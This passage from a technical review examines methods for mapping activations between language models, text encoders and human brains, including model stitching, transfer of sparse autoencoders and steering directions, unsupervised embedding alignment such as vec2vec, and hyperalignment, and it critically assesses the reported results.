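Models from the same family usually share much of their training data and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Chen and colleagues tested three such pairs: Pythia with 70 and 160 million parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 with two and nine billion parameters. They fitted affine maps in both directions at once by direct matching on web text. The training loss also penalised any difference between an activation and the result of translating it to the other model and back.

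They first used the maps as stitching layers and measured how well the stitched models predicted the next token. The table gives the average prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, so lower is better. The percentages compare each stitched model with the model that supplied its upper layers.

| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small into large | Large into small |
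|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8%) |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original performance, which is too favourable. The scale is logarithmic, so a rise from 2.36 to 3.28 means that the typical probability of the correct token fell to about 40 per cent of its former value. No stitched model did better than the small model alone, and only GPT-2 small feeding into GPT-2 medium matched it.

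Translating an activation into the other model's coordinates and back raised the loss much less. The increase was under 1 per cent in every pair when the activation came from the small model, and 1 to 13 per cent when it came from the large model, because the small model's narrower layer can't hold all the information. The maps therefore preserve nearly all of the small model's information, but the larger model's upper layers can't make full use of it. However, the round trip is an easy test, because training penalised the maps for round-trip errors.

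### Carrying a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks an activation vector into a few parts taken from a long list of learned features. Its encoder gives each feature a strength, and training keeps most strengths at zero for any one token. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to reconstruct the activation. Researchers use SAEs because many features correspond to recognisable things, such as a topic or a position in a list.

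An SAE needs both transfer rules. The encoder takes activations as input, so its weights follow the probe rule, and the decoder's directions follow the steering rule. Chen and colleagues show that a small model's SAE can be converted into a new SAE for a large model without training the new one. Applying the new SAE gives exactly the same result as translating the large model's activation down to the small model, applying the small model's SAE and translating the output back up.

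The transferred SAEs are usable but poor. The original SAEs left 11 to 21 per cent of the variance in the small models' activations unexplained, while the transferred ones left 39 to 52 per cent unexplained in the large models. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised prediction loss by 0.08 in the small model and by 0.96 in the medium one. Some of this error is unavoidable, because a transferred SAE can't use more independent directions than the small model has units.

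A transferred SAE works better as a starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, an SAE that started from the transferred weights needed 30 to 50 per cent less computation to explain about 90 per cent of the variance than one that started from random weights. That figure includes the computation used to fit the maps but applies only if the small model already has a trained SAE.

Chen and colleagues sorted GPT-2's features into structural and semantic ones. They had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. If a feature responded to every version, as one for the last comma in a list would, they counted it as structural, and they counted the rest as semantic. They then correlated each feature's estimated contribution to next-token predictions before and after transfer. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features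 tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all.

### Probes without retraining

Chen and colleagues also moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M on eight binary classification tasks. An ordinary linear probe trained only on the smaller model's activations reached similar accuracy to one trained on the larger model's.

Probes that used only a few SAE features were less reliable. Without retraining, they beat probes on random features for most tasks but did badly at identifying programming and human languages. Retraining the probes on the same transferred features recovered nearly all of the accuracy, so the features still contained the information but the old weights no longer read it correctly.

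### Making a model answer in another language

To test steering, Chen and colleagues used 20 European languages and the Gemma 2 pair. They computed a direction for each language from its mean difference with English, then set each activation's component along that direction to the average for text in the target language. They measured the percentage of replies in the target language to 163 prompts that did not ask for that language. The table gives the results for some of the languages.

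| Language | 2B, own direction | 2B, direction from 9B | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The German direction transferred almost perfectly both ways between the models, and the Czech direction failed both ways. The small model's French direction worked far better in the 9B model than the 9B model's own French direction, so its nominal retention was more than 700 per cent. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese showed the same pattern. The 9B model's own directions for these languages were weak, so the ratio is a poor measure of how well the translation between models worked.

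This also distorts the averages. Across all 20 languages, directions carried from 2B to 9B had about 71 per cent of the effect of the 9B model's own, against 54 per cent from 9B to 2B. Without French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the 71 per cent falls to about 34, so the first average understates how hard it was to carry these directions to the larger model.

### A larger set of steering tasks

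Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, argue that models trained on similar data share one universal set of features, and that each model represents a different linear projection of it. If so, an affine map should connect the models' activations. They fitted such a map from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B on ten million tokens of varied text.

In a first demonstration, three SAE features transferred from the small model made the large one mention dogs, write in French or write in capital letters. Mapping the feature strengths directly to the large model's activations worked better than mapping the small model's activation vectors, perhaps because an activation vector mixes many features.

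They then took steering directions for 13 multiple-choice tasks, on topics such as openness to new experience or support for duty-based ethics. For each question, they measured how strongly the 9B model favored one answer over the other, once with its own direction and once with the one carried over from the 2B model. The average correlation between the two sets of measurements ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across the tasks.

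These correlations don't measure how much of a direction's effect survives the transfer. A transferred direction with half the effect of the model's own on every question could still produce a perfect correlation. Questions also differ in which answer the model prefers without steering, so even a direction that did nothing would produce some correlation. At a steering strength of zero, the correlation would be exactly 1. The researchers also report small squared differences between the two sets of preferences, which are better evidence but still don't give the share of the effect that survived.

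The published formula for transferring a direction also adds the map's constant b, although b should cancel out. Adding it would give every transferred direction the same extra component, unrelated to the task.

Bello and colleagues' steering results support the hypothesis better than the comparison of the two models' SAEs, which they offer as further evidence. In that comparison, a linear map fitted one model's 16,384 decoder directions to the other's with much less error than it fitted random matrices. But if each direction has length 1, as is common in SAEs, the reported error of 114 leaves about 79 per cent of the squared size unexplained. A map with 3,584 free parameters for each output coordinate would leave about 78 per cent even if the two sets of directions were unrelated. Bello and colleagues also mention concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues that had mixed or negative results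 with affine maps.

### Using the vocabulary as paired examples

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map between models without running any text through them. A language model stores an output vector for every token in its vocabulary and scores the token by multiplying that vector with the final activation. Models with the same tokenizer share a vocabulary, so each token provides a pair of output vectors, one from each model. The researchers fitted the map by least squares on the pairs for 100,000 tokens, then applied it to steering directions from the middle layers.

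This is surprising because the fit doesn't involve the middle layers. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that a vector added early to the residual stream can still be present at the end, where it raises the scores of tokens whose output vectors point the same way. The tokens closest to a direction for short-sighted choices included "simpler" and "straightforward", both before and after the researchers transferred the direction from one Llama 3 model to another.

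The researchers steered the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 with directions for seven behaviours taken from versions with one and three billion parameters. In most cases, the effect changed with steering strength much as it did with the larger model's own direction. Directions for reducing toxic language also worked about as well as the receiving model's own in most transfers between the four sizes of GPT-2. The researchers compared curves and bars by eye and did not calculate how much of the effect was retained.

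The method depends on the two models' token vectors having similar geometry. To measure this, Lee and colleagues computed the cosine similarities among the same 20,000 tokens in each model and correlated them between models. The correlations were high within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but low within Gemma 2. Some of the larger Llama 3 models use separate vectors for reading tokens in and for scoring them as output, and only their output vectors matched the rest of the family.

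The researchers did not test steering in Gemma 2. But in the two previous studies, maps fitted on activations carried some directions between Gemma 2 models, so a vocabulary mismatch doesn't rule out transfer by another map.

### How much of the steering map is a rotation?

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, also use words as pairs but account for the layers between the chosen layer and the final one. They compute how a small change in an activation at the chosen layer alters the final layer, average this over many texts, and combine it with a word's output vector. The result is the direction at the chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. The matrix of these sensitivities is called the Jacobian, so the collection of word directions is called J-space.

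They took 17 models from five families, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, which gave 56 ordered pairs across families. For each pair, they fitted an orthogonal map on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Steering towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor", so they recorded how each transferred direction changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words. They compared these changes with those produced by the receiving model's own direction, using a rank correlation where 1 means the changes rank the words in the same order.

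| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Linear map fitted on output vectors only | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Orthogonal, with the word pairs shuffled | 0 or below | 0 or below |

Murphy and Brostow summarise this by saying that a rotation recovers 92 per cent of the best linear map's steering effect. This isn't comparable with the 44 to 93 per cent that Sadeghi and Becker report, which is a share of the effect of the receiver's own direction. The two measures can give very different results. When the researchers carried word directions between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text, a rotation kept about 85 per cent of the best linear map's effect but only 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the receiver's own direction.

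The correlations also measure only whether a direction has the right pattern of side effects, so a direction could score well but be weak. Within those limits, the study found a consistent result across far more models than the other studies covered. A rotation alone can carry most of what a linear map can carry between these models. Correcting for how widely each model's vectors spread in different directions closed nearly all of the remaining gap, so the rotation falls short mainly because it can't stretch some directions more than others.

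The map in the third row of the table resembles Lee and colleagues' method because it is also computed only from the output vectors. It did reasonably well at the two depths shown, but nearer the input it reached only 0.44 to 0.48, while maps that used the Jacobian reached about 0.85. This fits the residual-stream explanation, because a vector added early passes through more layers that can change its effect.

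### What predicts the loss?

These studies don't establish that directions transfer better within a model family than across families, because none of them transferred the same concept by the same method in both settings. Sentiment directions kept at least 65 per cent of their effect between models from different companies, while directions for Czech and Latvian failed to transfer between two sizes of Gemma 2.

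Model size matters in some comparisons. All three stitched pairs lost proportionally more when the small model fed the large one. Excluding the misleading cases, language directions also transferred less well from small models to large ones. In Murphy and Brostow's models, similarity between families rose with size up to about one billion parameters and then levelled off. Bello and colleagues leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion.

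Steering retention varies more clearly with the concept, averaging 75 per cent for sentiment and 58 per cent for truthfulness in Sadeghi and Becker's table, though probe retention hardly differs between the two. It also varies with the receiving model. Directions carried into Qwen kept 77 per cent of their effect on average, compared with about 60 per cent for those carried into Gemma.

There is less evidence about layers, because most of the studies tested transfer at only one or two depths. Murphy and Brostow found that the geometry of J-space became more similar between models towards the output, but steering transferred slightly better in the middle layers. The layers may not have to correspond closely. Chen and colleagues matched layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 33 of the 9B model for their language directions. Bello and colleagues matched it with layer 20 of the 9B model, and steering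 worked in both studies.

The text used to fit the map is probably an important cause of loss. Chen and colleagues found that steering transferred better for languages more common in the web text they used. Rare languages may also be harder for the models themselves, but that can't fully explain the difference, because both Gemma models could be steered into Greek more than 80 per cent of the time with their own directions. Transfer was also weak for directions that control the format of a reply. The researchers suspect this is because the fitting text lacked the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

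A map's overall fit is a poor guide to which directions will survive. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker's map from LLaMA to Gemma explained the most variance on the concept texts, 26 per cent, but had the lowest steering retention. Their map from Gemma to Qwen explained the least, 13 per cent, but had the highest retention. Anyone relying on a transferred direction would therefore need to test its effect in the receiving model.

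## Can two systems be aligned without shared examples?

Most of the maps described so far depend on paired examples, such as a film that everyone watches or anchors that every network processes. Sometimes no pairs are available. Two laboratories may have scanned different people looking at different pictures, or someone may have a database of text embeddings without the texts or the model that produced them. There is then a cloud of activation vectors for each system, but no record of which points correspond. Unless labels or another model link the two systems, the map can only be inferred from the shapes of the clouds.

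### When the shape is enough

Suppose networks A and B both place the same four inputs at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). With paired examples, Procrustes alignment would find the correct map. Without them, four rotations (by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) and four reflections all map A's square exactly onto B's, but only one of these eight maps sends every input to its correct corner.

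An asymmetric shape removes the ambiguity. Moving the corner at (1, 1) out to (2, 2) in both networks rules out six of the eight maps, but a reflection across the diagonal still fits, because it only swaps the corners on either side. Moving the corner to (3, 1) instead rules out the reflection too. If B's shape were then rotated by 90 degrees, that corner would lie at (−1, 3), and only the same rotation would map A's four points onto B's.

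Real data are harder to align because, if the two systems received different inputs, no point has an exact partner and the clouds match only in their dense regions and gaps. Even when partners exist, there are n! ways to pair n points, which is too many to try, so a search may settle on a wrong pairing that looks better than similar pairings.

### Translating text embeddings with vec2vec

A text encoder turns a passage into one vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate between two encoders from separate sets of texts. It has four parts:

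1. **Adapters.** A small nonlinear network for each encoder moves its embeddings into a shared space. Another network, common to both encoders, processes them there, and an output adapter moves the result into either encoder's space.
2. **An adversarial term.** A discriminator network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to fool it. Other discriminators do the same in the shared space.
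3. **A cycle term.** This penalises any difference between an embedding and the result of translating it to the other encoder and back. A similar term covers the trip into the shared space and straight back.
4. **A geometry term.** This keeps the dot products among translated embeddings consistent with those in the target space.

The adversarial term alone is satisfied by any map that makes the clouds coincide, even one that mismatches the texts. The other terms favour maps that are reversible and roughly preserve the cloud's shape. But if the cloud is symmetric, none of these terms can distinguish the correct map from one that also applies the symmetry. For example, rotating the square by 90 degrees produces the same cloud, can be reversed exactly and preserves every dot product.

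The researchers used five encoders (GTR, GTE, E5, Stella and Granite) and trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages from search questions and Wikipedia answers. They checked whether a translated embedding was closer to the target encoder's embedding of the same passage than to its embeddings of 8,191 other passages. It was closer for 82 to 100 per cent of passages, depending on the pair of encoders.

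Six of the 20 ordered pairs aren't a real test of translation, because GTE, E5 and Stella all build on the language model BERT and their embeddings matched at least 99 per cent of the time without translation. In the other 14 pairs, untranslated embeddings almost never matched, while vec2vec's translations matched 95 per cent of the time on average. The cosine similarities, which reached 0.92, are much weaker evidence. From GTR to GTE, vec2vec scored 0.87, but a baseline that matched almost no passages scored 0.85.

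Performance fell on text unlike the training data, and the same 14 pairs averaged 21 per cent on medical records. Translation to and from CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, ranged from zero to 72 per cent and failed in both directions with GTE and E5. The method is also fragile. For one pair of encoders, removing any one of the cycle term, the geometry term or the discriminators in the shared space cut matching from 91 per cent to zero.

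### Finding a rotation from clusters

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, dispenses with adversarial training and fits a linear map that stays close to orthogonal:

1. Subtract each cloud's average, scale every vector to length 1 and divide each cloud into 20 clusters.
2. Compute the similarities among the cluster centres within each space, and search for the pairing of clusters that makes the two sets of similarities agree best. Repeat this 30 times with new clusters, so that no single bad pairing dominates.
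3. Compute relative representations with the matched centres as anchors. Pair each embedding in A with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in B, and fit a Procrustes map to these makeshift pairs.
4. Translate A's embeddings with that map, find their nearest neighbours in B and refit, many times over. One last round matches 500 smaller clusters.

On the same 20 pairs of encoders, this matched 96 to 100 per cent of passages, so the encoders' clouds must be close to rotated copies of one another, and irregular enough that only one rotation aligns them well. It used about 26,000 passages per encoder and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas Dar reports that vec2vec takes one to seven days to train on a graphics processor. GTR and GTE were the difficult pair. With 20 clusters the search often settled on a worse map, and even with 30 it occasionally did so from GTR to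 GTE, matching about 90 per cent of passages.

### Turning one cloud until it fits

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu search for the rotation directly in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026). They scale every activation vector to length 1, which puts both clouds on a sphere, and start from a random orthogonal matrix. They adjust the matrix to raise the average of exp(−θ²/2σ²) over every combination of a rotated point and a target point, where θ is the angle between them. The width σ starts large, so the clouds first match in overall shape, and shrinks until only close neighbours affect the average.

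Early in this search, while σ is large, symmetry makes several rotations fit about equally well, and the search can settle on a wrong one. The researchers therefore restart it 50 times and keep the rotation with the highest score. On CIFAR-10, the highest scores coincided with accurate stitching, so the score can help detect a failed alignment without any paired examples.

The method was tested by stitching together pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture. The table gives the accuracy of the stitched networks in per cent. Latent functional maps are an earlier method, used here without paired examples.

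| Dataset | Procrustes, 1,024 pairs | Hyperspherical matching, no pairs | Latent functional maps, no pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.8 | 96.6 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.5 | 72.8 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.5 | 31.2 | 1.4 |

Removing the pairs reduced performance only slightly on the two easier datasets. But the test was easier than vec2vec's because both networks processed the same 1,024 images, so every point had an exact partner, even though the method wasn't given the matches. The researchers also compared settings by their stitching accuracy on CIFAR-10, a measure that requires labels.

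CLIP embeddings and word vectors often still needed a few anchors. The method uses these anchors to set the starting rotation and gives them more weight in the score. With 100 English words and their French translations as anchors, it ranked "forêt" first for "forest", which was not an anchor. For "bird" it ranked "oiseau" seventh, below the French words for fish and chicken.

### People who looked at different pictures

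Wasserman, Beliy and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Brain-to-Brain Transformation with No Shared Data*, aligned brains without shared stimuli by predicting the missing responses rather than relying on shape. They used the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, who mostly saw different photographs, and trained an encoding model for each person. When only the first person had seen a photograph, they used the second person's model to predict the second person's response. They paired the recorded response with the predicted one and fitted a linear map on many such pairs. They also added 6,000 photographs that neither person had seen and predicted both responses.

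The study tested the maps on 300 photographs that everyone had seen, and averaged the correlation between translated and recorded activity over all 56 ordered pairs of people. Maps fitted on 700 shared photographs scored 0.429. Maps fitted without shared photographs scored 0.407 with 700 examples and 0.435 with 1,600, and even with 200 they clearly outperformed anatomical alignment. However, the encoding models build on VGG19, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs, and they require a record of which image each person saw. The study shows that people need not see the same images, but it does not show that the shape of their brain activity is enough to determine the map.

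Wang, Ho and colleagues (2025) also use VGG19 in *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*. They feed one person's converted activity into another person's frozen decoder, and adjust the converter until the decoded features match those of the image the first person saw. As with task-loss matching, the converted activity might suit only that decoder, but it resembled the second person's recordings about as closely as activity from a converter fitted on paired scans did. A separate decoder for CLIP features also worked on it. Across 94 pairs of people from different datasets, pictures reconstructed from converted activity were only slightly harder to identify than those from a person's own decoder.

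Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, do rely on shape, using the same eight people as Wasserman and colleagues. For each person, they trained an encoder to compress brain activity into 128 numbers that stay similar when the person sees the same photograph again. They used mini-vec2vec to find ten candidate rotations for each ordered pair of people. From these they chose the most consistent set, in which going from one person to another through a third gives nearly the same result as going directly. They combined the chosen rotations into one common space.

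The test used 515 photographs that everyone had seen but that were left out of the fitting. The table shows how often one person's response to a photograph was closest to another person's response to the same photograph. Chance is 0.2 per cent.

| Alignment | Correct match (%) |
|---|---|
| None, on compressed scans | 0.7 |
| Through an image model's features, best case | 48 |
| Rotations found without pairs | 78 |
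| The same rotations combined in a common space | 82 |
| Procrustes with up to 485 shared photographs | 88 |

This study fitted the rotations without image labels or a pretrained network. It did use information about which scans were repeats of the same photograph, and a mask that selected reliably responding voxels in visual areas. All eight encoders also had the same design and training objective, which Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge may account for some of the agreement.

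In an earlier attempt, Nakamura, Kaji and colleagues (2024, *Unsupervised method for representation transfer from one brain to another*) found that raw scans from seven people watching films varied too much to align. So they used each person's scans to predict responses to 30,000 words from the words' vectors, then searched for rotations without using the word labels. Some pairs of people aligned nearly as well as they did with the labels, while others scored close to zero. Pairs with less similar geometry did worse. Everyone's predicted responses come from the same word vectors, so some of the shared shape may have come from those vectors rather than from the brains.

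### Matching points and carrying readouts

Finding the correct map from geometry alone does not guarantee that a readout will work through it, and a readout can work even when the map is wrong. In the square, a left-right reflection sends every input to the wrong corner, but a probe with weights (0, 1) still gives the right answers because it reads only height. By contrast, vec2vec matched every medical record correctly when translating from GTE to Stella, but a readout that suggested diseases from the translated embeddings succeeded for 68 per cent of records, compared with 96 per cent on Stella's own embeddings and 83 per cent with no translation.

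That readout embeds each possible label with the target encoder and picks the labels closest to the translated text. For tweets, it had to pick a correct topic from 19. For medical records, at least one of the ten closest disease descriptions, out of 2,673, had to be correct. The table gives averages for the 14 encoder pairs that needed translation, along with results from two other tests of readouts.

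| Study | Readout | After translation | Target's own | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, tweets | Topic | 30% | 29% | 107 |
| Jha and colleagues, medical records | Disease | 20% | 89% | 14 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, image classifiers | Image class | 60.4% | 63.2% | 95 |
| Marcos-Manchón and colleagues, people | Predicted voxel activity | 0.350 | 0.431 | 81 |

Retention in the first two rows is calculated with the untranslated scores, 11 and 9 per cent, as chance. The topic readout kept all its performance, but that performance was low even on the target's own embeddings. The disease readout works well on the target's own embeddings but lost most of its performance on the translated ones. Jha and colleagues also fed translated embeddings to a system that reconstructs text. For the best pairs of encoders, a language model classified the output as revealing some information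 about as many as 80 per cent of 50 sampled company emails. That is enough to make a leaked database of embeddings a privacy risk, though it is much less than recovering the text.

For the third row, Nakamura and colleagues trained two ResNet-20s on separate halves of CIFAR-10 and compressed their middle-layer activations to 32 numbers. They found a rotation by matching 1,600 representative points, then adjusted one network's compression to bring the two sets of compressed activations closer together. For the readout, they gave each translated image the most common label among its 20 nearest neighbours in the receiving network. The alignment used no labels, so the map couldn't have learned to pair the classes the way a stitch trained on the task can.

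In the last row, a linear readout is fitted to predict one person's voxel activity from the common space, then applied without refitting to another person's translated activity. The figure of 81 per cent may be too low, because the target's own score comes from predicting the same recordings that supplied the input. That readout could therefore reproduce some of the noise in those recordings as well as the response to the image.

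Hyperspherical matching also passed a test of this kind, since the upper half of a stitched network is a readout. Dar tested only matching. Wasserman and colleagues transferred an image decoder from one person to another, but judged the reconstructed pictures by eye.

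## Do the network methods do the same job as hyperalignment?

Researchers now use some of the same algorithms on brains and networks. For example, Dar wrote mini-vec2vec for text encoders, and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues then used it on brain scans. Hyperalignment and the network methods share much of their mathematics. They differ more in what researchers do with the translated activity and in how researchers judge whether a translation has worked.

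The table compares the methods as researchers usually apply them.

| Method | What the researcher fits | Family of maps | Shared examples needed | Pairwise or common space | Usual test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperalignment | One map per person, and an average to map to | Orthogonal | A film or other stimuli that everyone saw | Common space | A decoder trained on other people |
| Shared response model (SRM) | One set of patterns per system, and the shared responses | Orthogonal, with fewer dimensions | The same inputs for every system | Common space | Matching film segments, or variance explained |
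| Stitching by direct matching | One map | Orthogonal, linear or affine | Paired activations | Pairwise | The receiver's accuracy |
| Stitching by task loss | One map, trained through the receiver | Usually affine | Labelled inputs for the sender | Pairwise | The receiver's accuracy |
| Relative representations | No map, but a readout that takes similarities | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling cancel out | Anchors | Common coordinates | A transferred readout, or retrieval |
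| Matching without pairs | A map inferred from the shapes of the clouds | Near-orthogonal or nonlinear | None | Either | Retrieval |

### Hyperalignment as direct matching

For two systems, hyperalignment is the same as direct matching with an orthogonal map. Let A and B hold the paired activations, and let R₁ and R₂ be the orthogonal maps into the common space. The template is the average of AR₁ and BR₂, so each differs from it by half their difference. The total squared error is therefore ½‖AR₁ − BR₂‖², where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying both terms by R₂ᵀ preserves lengths, so the error equals ½‖AR₁R₂ᵀ − B‖². Minimising this is a Procrustes problem with the single map R₁R₂ᵀ.

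SRM is a version of hyperalignment with fewer dimensions. Chen and colleagues translate person j's scans into person i's voxels by multiplying them by WᵢWⱼᵀ, where each W holds one person's patterns for the k shared dimensions. This matrix keeps k directions from person j's scans, rotates them onto the matching directions for person i, and discards the rest.

Like SRM, reduced-rank stitching keeps only k directions, but it can stretch them, and it minimizes error only in the receiver's activations. SRM minimizes error in both systems, so its shared dimensions also have to account for as much of the sender's activity as possible, including activity that is of no use to the receiver.

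### Similarity matrices and readouts

Relative representations are closely related to representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two systems by correlating their similarity matrices. If every image serves as an anchor and similarity is measured by correlation, the relative representations together form the full similarity matrix that RSA uses, as Keller, Konkle and Conwell (2024) point out in *Towards the Use of Relative Representations for Lower-Dimensional, Interpretable Model-to-Brain Mappings*.

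*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) divides comparison methods into those that fit a map and those that compare similarity matrices. But the similarity matrices alone determine how well the best rotation would fit. The quality of the best Procrustes fit depends on the sum of the singular values of AᵀB, and the squares of those values are the non-zero eigenvalues of the product of the two similarity matrices, AAᵀ and BBᵀ. In the two-unit example from the beginning, the singular values 8 and 2 add up to 10, which is also the total squared length of each network's activations, so the fit is perfect. Linear CKA sums the squares of the same singular values, which gives more weight to the strongest directions.

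The similarity matrices don't provide the rotation. Hyperalignment within one brain region leaves each person's similarity matrix unchanged, so the RSA score stays the same. A decoder trained on other people can nevertheless become far more accurate. The searchlight version changes the matrices because it moves information in from neighbouring cortex. Haxby and colleagues report that it raised the correlation between people's matrices by 46 to 75 per cent for films.

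Similarity scores are precisely related to readouts that researchers fit separately on each system. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, imagine giving every input a random target value and fitting the best linear readout on each system. If the fit penalises large weights, linear CKA equals the average agreement between the two readouts' outputs over all such targets. Penalising large outputs instead gives a score based on canonical correlation analysis.

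Harvey and colleagues also prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small difference between the readouts, averaged over random targets. The converse holds only when activity is concentrated in a few dimensions. But a researcher usually cares about one concept, and agreement can be much higher on the best target than on the worst. The two readouts are also fitted separately, so the theorem doesn't show that either would work on the other system's activity.

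### Running a network on brain activity

A stitched network uses the receiver's own upper layers as the readout. In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) built one with a brain as the sender. They replaced the activations at one layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, with linearly translated brain activity and ran the remaining layers. They fitted the linear map by direct matching and tested it on new images. Two datasets came from scans of humans viewing 1,916 and 1,200 images, and a third came from electrodes in two macaques that saw 3,200 images.

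In the human data, activity from the visual regions drove the network towards the right category more often than chance. Ordinary classifiers trained directly on the same scans did no better than chance. One dataset had only two images per category, so those classifiers had almost nothing to learn from, whereas VGG-16 had already been trained on a million photographs.

Every brain region worked best when connected to a late network layer, even primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. Earlier studies, which compared shared variance, had matched early regions with early layers. Sexton and Love conclude that early regions also carry information about object category, which later regions send back to them.

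A simpler explanation is that late layers need less detailed input, so noisy scans are good enough for them. But Sexton and Love found that image pixels translated in the same way worked best at the earliest layers, and that noise added at one layer shrank in later ones. These results weaken the explanation but don't rule it out, because the pixels had no measurement noise.

Training the map on the task loss gave a similar pattern across layers but lower accuracy than direct matching. Between two networks, training on the task loss usually gives higher accuracy. The result was perhaps different here because the brain datasets are so small. The directly matched map also generalised to categories left out of the fitting, so it was not just learning where to put each category.

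Nobody can load a translated scan into someone's visual cortex. Neurofeedback, in which people learn to produce a target pattern of brain activity, is the closest equivalent. Haxby and colleagues describe a study that used other people's hyperaligned data to build the target for participants who had never been exposed to the stimulus.

In most brain studies, the readout is therefore a decoder that the experimenters fitted. Its success shows that information is present in a form the decoder can use, but not that the brain uses it. For example, *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI* (2026) trained a decoder on one person and applied it to another person's aligned activity. The decoder retrieved the right image 94.0 per cent of the time for one pair of people and 57.1 per cent for another, compared with under 1 per cent without alignment.

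### Noise and the choice of reference

A trained network normally gives the same activations each time it processes a given image, but brain scans vary from one viewing to the next. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling for the scans, the highest score any prediction could reach on such noisy recordings.

Suppose two recordings of the same voxel's responses to the same images correlate at 0.5. A perfect prediction of the underlying response would correlate with either recording at √0.5, or about 0.71. If the prediction is another person's equally noisy voxel, the limit falls to 0.5, because both sides contain noise. A correlation of 0.45 would therefore be close to the limit for two such voxels, though it would be poor for two networks. Combining many of the other person's voxels averages out some of their noise and raises the limit.

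Comparing a transferred decoder with the person's own decoder partly corrects for noise in the test data, because both are tested on the same data. The result still depends on how much data the person's own decoder was trained on. *Aligning brain functions boosts the decoding of visual semantics in novel subjects* (2023) tested a decoder of what a picture shows on people whose data had not been used to train it. The transferred decoder improved slightly with more alignment data, but it did not always match one trained on plenty of the person's own data.

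### Anchors for brain scans

Relative representations should suit brain data, since they need only a few hundred shared images. Maiorca describes a test on the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. For each person and hemisphere, the researchers trained a small network on the scans to classify the images the person saw. They converted that network's activations to relative representations, using 300 randomly chosen images as anchors.

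Searching for the same image among another person's responses gave a mean reciprocal rank between 0.07 and 0.19, depending on the pair of people, where 1 is perfect. This was clearly better than comparing the small networks' activations directly, or after reducing each person's data to 300 principal components. However, neither baseline used paired examples, so neither had much chance of aligning two people. A Procrustes map fitted on the same 300 images would have been a fairer comparison. The small networks also learned from image labels, which may account for some of the agreement. The test did not transfer a decoder.

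Keller and colleagues compared 60 vision models with brains. They replaced each model's features with similarities to 10, 100 or 1,000 random anchor images, and measured how well these similarities matched brain scans from the same dataset. With 100 anchors, the scores were close to those from the full features, which usually number in the thousands. The gap was smaller in higher visual areas that respond to objects than in early visual cortex. In the simplest comparison for the higher areas, using only ten anchors barely changed the score. The score may depend mostly on a few broad distinctions between images, which ten similarities could capture without preserving everything in the model.

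Keller and colleagues applied anchors only to the models. In a preliminary analysis, they found that using anchors for the scans as well made the match significantly worse. Noise is a likely reason, because each similarity between scans compares two noisy patterns, whereas a network's similarities are exact. The classifiers in the study that Maiorca describes may have helped by filtering out some of that noise first.

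### Which maps connect one animal to another?

Researchers can find out which family of maps a population of animals requires instead of choosing one in advance. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of maps that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. They argue that comparisons between a network and a brain should use the same set, to test whether the network could pass for another member of the population.

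A good set of maps should match the same brain area across animals but fail to match different areas. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average mismatch with the same area in other animals and b is the average mismatch with different areas. A score near 1 means the areas are well separated.

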